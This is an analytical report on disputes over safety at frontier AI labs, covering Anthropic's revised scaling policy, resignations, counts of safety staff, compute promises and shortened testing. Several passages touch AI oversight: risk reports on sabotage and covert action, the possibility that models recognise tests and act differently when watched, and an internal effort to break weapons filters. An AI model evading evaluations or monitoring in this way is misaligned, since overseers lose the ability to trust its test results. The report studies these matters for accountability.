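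## Disputes over safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and their company has since presented itself as the most safety-minded of the frontier labs, according to PBS. Fortune (2026) reports that until 2026 Anthropic largely avoided the public resignations that had embarrassed OpenAI. That year it withdrew a promise to stop work on models it could not make safe, and one of its researchers left with a warning that reached more than 100 million people. A safety researcher also left Google DeepMind over a contract with the US military.

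### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards ready if a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, includes filters that block dangerous requests and security that should stop criminals, though not the best government hackers, from stealing a model.

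Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also set out what would happen if the safeguards were late. Anthropic would try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete it if the problem was theft. Meanwhile it would pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced much of this:

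| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | No such promise | Dropped |
| Pausing | Pause training when a model outgrows the security in place | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Weakened |
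| Models that lack safeguards | Withdraw or delete them if temporary measures fail | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Dropped |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | Kept |
| Security against government hackers | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry, with research towards it at Anthropic | Weakened |
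| AI that does AI research | A written case that risk is acceptable once a model can replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, and the written case is only a recommendation | Weakened |
| Sabotage by an AI system | No separate category | Regular reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Added |
| Safety goals | No public list | A public "roadmap" of non-binding goals | Added |
| Overall level of risk | Summaries of tests on new models | A report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models | Added |
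| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise | An effort to match them if the cost is similar | Added |
| Former staff | Free to raise safety concerns in public | The same | Kept |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. To do so, Anthropic had to admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was conditional in principle.

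The default still changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. As a result, the weaker safeguards now stay in place when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic says in the policy that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation applies. The new promises to delay also don't cover a close race against one reckless competitor, the case that worries people most. In April the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

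On 10 February, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the AI research threshold it had used for this assessment. It has since reworded the new threshold twice, and acknowledged in the July 2026 version of the policy that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

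### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing development alone. It says that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

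Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have come out. The US government had meanwhile lost interest in safety rules. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

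The old policy may also have encouraged Anthropic to deceive itself. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to decide that its models had not crossed one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thinks specific commitments were a mistake for reasons like this. The trouble over Opus 4.6 fits his argument, but it also fits the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule because the rule was about to constrain the company.

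Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but changed their minds. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an open change to a promise it would break or use the footnote to avoid. They still think Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thanks the company for its candour, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust each other in future.

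Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an accusation that the company had quietly weakened earlier versions of the policy. The policy's change log records two of the changes in question. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one, and that May it narrowed its protection against theft by employees. The changes were quiet in the sense that few people read change logs, but the company did not hide them.

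The revision is good evidence for part of the claim that labs deprioritised safety. Anthropic now promises less than it did, and its executives say competition is a reason. But it did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it says it fears losing influence over safety rather than losing customers. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, because a lab that falls behind loses both influence and customers.

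Anthropic also stood firm in a dispute with the US government that week. On the day the new policy came out, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its ban on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic is challenging this in court.

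### Two resignations and a risk report

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the same month as the revision. *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, a hostile blog post by Bartee, says he had led that team and calls his letter self-serving. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Sharma left to pursue poetry and warned that "the world is in peril". The warning is too general to show whether Anthropic's priorities had changed.

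Jacob Coxon was much more specific when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he said that AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed the same fear in private.

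Coxon gave up money to say this, as he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he said in the same interview that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but expected competition to force compromises later. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had found the company's safety efforts sincere, but no longer believed that any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

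Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic had neglected its safety staff, because his complaint was about the race itself and he did not exempt companies that take safety seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

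Anthropic had provided more concrete evidence of lapses three weeks earlier. Its August 2026 risk report, which the revised policy requires, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) says the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that was apparently stronger than any it sold. It did not plan to release the model, but it was not slowing development in general.

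According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same report revealed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Such filters are part of ASL-3, which Anthropic had said it would maintain whatever its rivals did. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but Anthropic lowered its own February assessment because of the gap.

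A rating of "low" is compatible with Hubinger's 10%, because Anthropic was rating the models it had in August, while Hubinger was thinking about those of the next ten years. Even the August rating rests on a chain of judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and Coxon also said that models routinely did so.

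Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports and changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to reveal them. He calls the result moderately good news if Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. Employees can compare the public version with the full one, which helps protect against such omissions. In February Anthropic promised to show the full version to all staff with ordinary clearance. In July it changed this to at least 200 employees, with a slightly censored version for the rest, because the company had grown and some details were sensitive. It has also given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to ask for an external review.

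The non-binding goals have had some effect too. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of breaking its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find faults. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

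### Google's pledge against weapons

When DeepMind's leaders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement barred the use of its technology for military or intelligence purposes, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, and Google abandoned the contract. The company then published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean also pledged that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding to do so.

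On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal.

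Alex Turner, who researched alignment at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent its deal with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he says he began campaigning in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the parts of the department involved. He widened his campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for contracts without restrictions.

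Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a system of oversight. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, which would have created a seven-seat review body under Google's chief scientist. The body could only have advised managers and delayed contracts by up to ten days, but Google's AI staff would have learned from a yearly report whenever managers overruled it. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. More junior people looked at it first, and Turner never heard back from the senior ones. A few weeks later he learned from a group chat that Google had signed, and he left on 9 June.

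Google has said little in public about the contract. When Nolan asked about the employees' campaign, a spokesperson addressed only their attempt to form a union, saying that Google valued "constructive dialogue with employees". Hassabis has defended the change of principles, saying that "nothing's changed about our principles", that Google needs to work with democratic governments, and that it still weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google dropped out of the bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review, so its reviews can stop some projects. But when a contract allows any lawful purpose on a classified network, a company has few ways to find out how its technology is used, and it can't weigh the harms of uses it doesn't know about.

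Turner's essay gives only his side of the dispute. He doesn't know why the policy staff fell silent, and he says he is guessing that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean left Google that summer without publicly linking his departure to the contract. The dates and wording of the broken promises don't depend on Turner's account, and they show that Google now promises less than it did in 2018. Competition may be part of the reason, since several rivals had already signed, but Google had also just watched the government punish Anthropic for refusing, which is a different pressure from a race to release products.

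Turner's resignation also does not fit the usual division between AI safety and AI ethics. He worked on controlling future machines but resigned over surveillance, border enforcement and weapons, subjects that DAIR might have chosen. Anthropic, which talks about extinction more than most companies, took the public stand that did it the most damage on two of the same subjects. These two cases don't show what is typical, but they are hard to explain if concern about catastrophe makes people indifferent to present harm. Turner was also disappointed in some leading figures of AI safety. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed a call for "red lines" that named autonomous weapons, but he says they stayed publicly silent when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

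### xAI and the problem of a baseline

Rosie Campbell testified that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, but she had inside knowledge only of OpenAI. Her testimony is not a substitute for a count of xAI's safety staff or a record of which launches they delayed.

The claim that labs deprioritised safety is also harder to apply to xAI. Anthropic and Google made detailed promises that anyone can compare with later versions. A company that had always employed few safety researchers and promised little could be more dangerous than either without having deprioritised anything. The closest thing to a baseline for xAI is Musk's signature on the pause letter of March 2023. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month and announced it in July.

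### Whether to leave or stay

In October 2026 Bengio published advice to safety-minded researchers titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Turner had already made a similar case. Employees often stay to keep "a seat at the table", a phrase Hassabis has also used to explain his own approach to Google. But Turner argues that the Pentagon contract may have been the clearest ethical test the Gemini project would ever face, and that all the influence of ethically minded staff produced no binding restriction. He adds that when people stay after their company crosses a line they pledged to defend, everybody else learns to ignore their next pledge.

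The usual argument for staying at an AI lab is that someone will build powerful AI, so it should be the most careful company. Fortune describes this as the reasoning inside Anthropic. But staff at several labs can believe this at once and all keep racing. Coxon complained to Axios of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people can use to justify going faster.

A better argument is that internal checks need people willing to use them. The full version of Anthropic's risk report is a safeguard only if some of its 200 readers would object to a misleading summary. OpenAI's safety staff helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. Even Turner's campaign achieved something from inside Google, where he persuaded Dean, one of the company's most senior people, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. His failure over a single contract, under heavy government pressure, is also weak evidence of whether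 safety staff can delay a faulty model.

The effect of a resignation depends on the person's job. Somebody like Coxon was making a lab's models more capable, but when an alignment researcher leaves, the lab loses some of the work that might make them safe and may hire someone less worried as a replacement. One resignation of either kind is unlikely to slow a large company much, so Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions" together, including agreements between labs on the pace of development. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying something similar through their union bid. They want the weapons pledge back, an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The union says 98% of its members who voted backed the bid, but the wider staff of about 1,000 had not voted.

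Resignation letters are also a poor guide to what most staff think, because people who resign in protest are much more likely to speak publicly than people who stay. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 safety researchers think it reckless. If ten of the 20 resign and eight of them speak out, while only two of the other 80 publicly defend the lab, then 80% of the public statements are hostile although only 20% of the researchers think the lab reckless. But staff who stay may also be alarmed and keep quiet to protect their salaries, shares and colleagues, as Coxon says they do. Staying does not always mean being satisfied, since Hubinger agreed with a departing critic and went back to work.

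Anthropic has promised in its policy since at least 2025 that no agreement will stop former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI used to ask departing employees not to criticise it. A researcher's silence after leaving Anthropic is therefore somewhat better evidence of contentment than the silence of one who left OpenAI during that period.

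## How many people, how much computing power and how much money

Researchers who resign and speak out are not a fair sample of those who stay. Payrolls and records of who used a company's chips cover everyone, so they should be a better test of the deprioritisation claim. But AI companies publish very few of these figures. Outsiders have made their own estimates, and two estimates of the safety staff at one company can differ more than tenfold.

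### Counts of safety staff

The best-known estimate comes from the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called her estimate rough. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

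A September 2025 census of AI safety organisations used a stricter test. Its compiler read the organisations' websites and research, then estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one full-time worker) they had on technical safety research. The compiler had made a similar estimate for the whole field in 2022.

*Fortune* published two figures for OpenAI's safety staff in 2024. The first, in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April and kept track of colleagues working on the dangers of AGI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave the size of the Superalignment team when OpenAI dissolved it.

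| Date | Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Technical safety, all organisations | About 300 FTEs | Census compiler's earlier estimate |
| Before the 2024 departures | AGI safety at OpenAI | About 30 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| May 2024 | Remaining Superalignment staff | About 25 | Kahn |
| August 2024 | AGI safety at OpenAI | About 16 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| September 2025 | Technical safety, all organisations | About 600 FTEs | Census |
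| September 2025 | Technical safety at OpenAI | 15 FTEs | Census |
| September 2025 | Technical safety at Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | Census |
| September 2025 | Technical safety at Anthropic | 40 FTEs | Census |
| March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four labs | About 373 (3.4%) | Olson, as summarised by Mentat |
| March 2026 | Safety staff at OpenAI | About 200 | Mentat |
| March 2026 | Safety staff at xAI | 2 or 3 | Mentat |

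OpenAI has 15 safety staff in one row and about 200 in another from six months later. Different definitions explain this gap much better than a hiring spree. The census compiler looked for teams that did only technical safety research or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss many people who sometimes worked on safety. Olson's definition is unclear, and Mentat notes that a count of "safety roles" could include anything from alignment research to trust and safety or policy.

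OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If 200 of them worked on safety, that was 4.4% of its staff, compared with under 3% at the other three labs combined. OpenAI lost so many safety researchers in 2024 that a larger share than its rivals, including Anthropic, seems unlikely. More likely, the count included kinds of work at OpenAI that it left out at the other labs.

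The census is the closest thing to a multi-year series, and it shows rapid growth. Technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and staff in policy, governance and campaigning rose from about 100 to 500. Most of this growth was outside the AI companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta together had only about 90 of the 620 technical FTEs in the 2025 data, and Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50, had more than any one of them. The field could therefore double even if every frontier lab cut its safety team.

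The census also gives each organisation a founding date and a single size, so a curve drawn from it rises with each new organisation but can't show existing teams growing or shrinking. The loss of half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff would not appear in the curve. The non-technical count includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with 15 people each, though many people would put them under AI ethics. Readers complained that the census had missed university researchers and Chinese institutes. One, who worked at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was about the risks of advanced AI.

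Kokotajlo's figures are the only before-and-after count of a safety group inside a frontier lab. By his count, the group shrank from 30 people to 16, or by 47%, within months. He had left OpenAI before the lower count, so he must have got some of it from former colleagues. He also counted only people concerned with future systems. OpenAI had others working on the safety of the models it was selling, and Goldman adds that some Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI's total safety staff might even have grown that year.

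Still, the people who left were not easy to replace. They included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Goldman points out that researchers who worried about AGI had invented some of the best methods for keeping current models from writing malware or racist abuse. A year later, the census counted 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI. If the two counts covered the same sort of people, this suggests that the company had not rebuilt the group.

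### One payroll, several answers

Suppose an AI company grows from 4,000 to 16,000 employees in two years. Over that time, it goes from 60 to 120 alignment researchers, from 40 to 80 people who test models for dangerous abilities, from 100 to 600 people in security, from 50 to 200 in policy, and from 150 to 1,000 in content moderation. The table adds one group at a time.

| Who counts as safety staff | At the start | Share of 4,000 | Two years later | Share of 16,000 |
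|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | 60 | 1.5% | 120 | 0.75% |
| Plus testers of dangerous abilities | 100 | 2.5% | 200 | 1.25% |
| Plus security | 200 | 5% | 800 | 5% |
| Plus policy | 250 | 6.25% | 1,000 | 6.25% |
| Plus content moderation | 400 | 10% | 2,000 | 12.5% |

Although the alignment team has doubled in size, its share of the company's workforce has halved. By the broadest definition of safety staff, their number has grown fivefold and their share of the workforce has risen. If the count stops at security or policy, their share has not changed.

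Whether the halved share matters depends on what the 12,000 new people do. If most of them sell software to banks, they don't make models any harder to align, and the company has twice as many people working on alignment as before. If most of them make models more capable, the alignment team has more work to do each year. Alignment staff should therefore be compared with capabilities researchers rather than total staff. Content moderation work grows with the number of customers, so moderators are better compared with users. Outsiders rarely have the figures for either comparison.

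Real companies have been growing at about this pace. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish. It would need about 355 safety staff by then to keep the 4.4% share that the March figures imply. If it hired no more safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5%. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's investor prospectus.

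### What the job advertisements show

Many of the new jobs are in sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the openings on the labs' hiring pages in early March for the research group Epoch AI. Over a year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the rise came from openings for engineers and advisers who help customers use AI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

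OpenAI listed 21 openings in chip design, 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings in all. On that basis, nearly 200 were in sales and about 50 in research.

These are percentages of vacancies, and the mix of jobs a company advertises can differ greatly from the mix of its staff. If a lab with 1,000 researchers and 100 salespeople advertises 10 research jobs and 30 sales jobs, sales makes up 75% of its openings, but salespeople will still be only 11% of the two groups combined once all the jobs are filled. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none. Comparisons between labs can mislead too. Google DeepMind, for example, advertises few sales jobs because Google already has a sales force to sell Gemini models.

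The study has no separate category for safety. It counts both alignment researchers and people who improve models' coding ability as research, so the number of safety openings could have risen or fallen over the year. The advertisements do show that two companies put more of their recruitment into sales, which probably means that more of the people in meetings about launch dates have sales targets.

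### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

Safety research requires computing power as well as people. Researchers have to train or run a large model to test whether a method works on one, and managers have to choose between that experiment and other uses of the same hardware. OpenAI made the most famous promise about this choice when it announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023.

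In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team and said it would devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to solving superintelligence alignment over the next four years. It called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

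The promise applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and not to anything it bought later. How to spread it over four years was anyone's guess. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which of several readings was right. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, they would work out roughly like this:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
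|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

Even on the most generous reading, the 20 units would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If its computing power had doubled each year from 100 units in the first year, it would have reached 800 by the fourth, and 20 units would have been 2.5% of the total.

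In May 2024, days after Leike resigned, Kahn reported that the team had never received close to 20%. About six people who knew the team's work told him that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than it had promised. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects that came up between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it had to drop more ambitious ideas because it lacked chips.

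Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in testimony to the US Senate that September. He said the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

No figure for the team's share of computing power appeared until 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz profiled Sam Altman in the *New Yorker*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to the profile as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with the worst chips. The full 20% that OpenAI had promised might have been worth more than $1 billion. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. Leike called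 the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool" for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's account changed in the summer of 2024. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked whether the company would honour its 20% promise and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep the promise "over multiple years". OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day, promising at least 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced by NDTV (2024).

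The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI, since it mentioned many teams. But it said the 20% was for controlling machines more intelligent than people, and described that work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of ChatGPT. A filter that stops ChatGPT from insulting people would count towards the 20% under Altman's 2024 wording but not under the 2023 wording. His post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he was promising a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have.

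OpenAI may not yet have broken the promise in the narrowest sense, because the four years run until July 2027 and a team that gets 1% at first would fit the last row of the table. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, and an executive who thinks the promise is unrealistic is unlikely to be saving computing power to keep it later.

This is the best numerical evidence for the deprioritisation claim, because OpenAI publicly set the baseline itself. The evidence that it fell short is good but imperfect, because most of the people who described the shortfall were anonymous and close to the team, and *The New Yorker*'s four sources may overlap with Kahn's six. Leike and Saunders spoke under their own names but gave no percentages. OpenAI has not published a figure that contradicts these accounts.

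The evidence about OpenAI's motive is weaker. Members of the team believed that OpenAI was saving its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. That seems more like a result of internal conflict than of competition with Google. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning, which fits better with Murati's remark that the promise was never realistic.

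### Anthropic's figure for one week

In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to figures the company published and Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters). For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that the public should know how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee it, and how labs divide up their computing power.

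Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably might be an example. Reclassifying such work could raise the 6% considerably without any change in how computing power was used.

News reports can easily misstate such a definition. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". But the 6% is a share of research computing only, and Anthropic also uses a great deal of computing power to answer its customers. If research used half of all Anthropic's computing power, safety's share of the total would be 3%. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research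 Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates of the sample, 13 to 20 July, but presents the 12% as the share of research computing used by AI-driven research, which is a different measurement.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 1% to 2% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic cares at least three times as much about safety. The OpenAI figure is one team's share of the company's computing power in 2023 and 2024, while the Anthropic figure is the share of research computing that went to all safety work in 2026. OpenAI's other safety teams also had computing power, but nobody has said how much.

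A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of the company's 100 units of computing power in an ordinary week. If the company starts a training run that needs another 50, safety's share drops to 4% even though its researchers have as much computing power as before. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, which should even out such swings. It also plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor the measurements. If it keeps the same definition, they will form the first real series on how a frontier lab divides its computing power.

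That series may soon be more useful than any headcount. Soni reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, more than five for every human employee. A lab could do far more safety research without hiring any new safety researchers, or it could hire a hundred of them and still use nearly all its agents to make the next model more capable.

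### Money

Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' review of the draft. A prospectus sets out a company's finances for investors, so it is the document most likely to contain a safety budget. The draft listed total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, of which $7.33 billion went on computing and infrastructure.

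In the same draft, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in a document where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, although companies like to say that safety and good products go together. The acknowledgement supports the premise behind the deprioritisation claim, that safety and products compete, but it doesn't show how Anthropic has divided the money.

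Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the July week was typical, 6% of that would be about $540 million in six months. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the spending went to research. If research took half, the figure would be about $270 million. Neither figure includes salaries. Even the lower one is much larger than the public and charitable grants for AI safety or ethics, though it is small compared with the rest of Anthropic's spending.

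No frontier lab is known to publish an audited safety budget or a consistently defined yearly count of safety staff. The figures that cover more than one date are the field census, Kokotajlo's two counts and Epoch AI's comparison of vacancies a year apart. None follows a whole company's safety staff over several years, so they can't show whether the labs as a group now devote more or less to safety than they used to. An audit alone would not be enough, because a company could raise its total by reclassifying its content moderators as safety staff.

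## Testing, release decisions and outside ratings

Release dates are less open to interpretation than counts of safety staff, which depend on how jobs are classified. If competition has weakened safety work, we would expect AI companies to test new models for less time, publish less about the results, or release models that did badly in their own tests. There is evidence of shorter tests and late reports from 2025, but OpenAI held models back several times in 2026.

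### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, including the upcoming o3. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

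Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Someone who knew about the GPT-4 tests said that some dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. A week-long test might have missed them.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests, so it needed less time. This is a fair point, since calendar time is a poor measure of effort when ten people testing for 26 weeks do as much work as 260 people testing for one. But automation mostly speeds up existing tests, and a tester who doesn't yet know what to look for may need the two months.

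Two of the complaints were about which models were tested rather than speed. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on dangerous subjects to see how much they could help a determined criminal, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also sometimes received an unfinished version of a model. OpenAI said these versions were nearly identical to the final ones, and that no agreed standard required the extra training.

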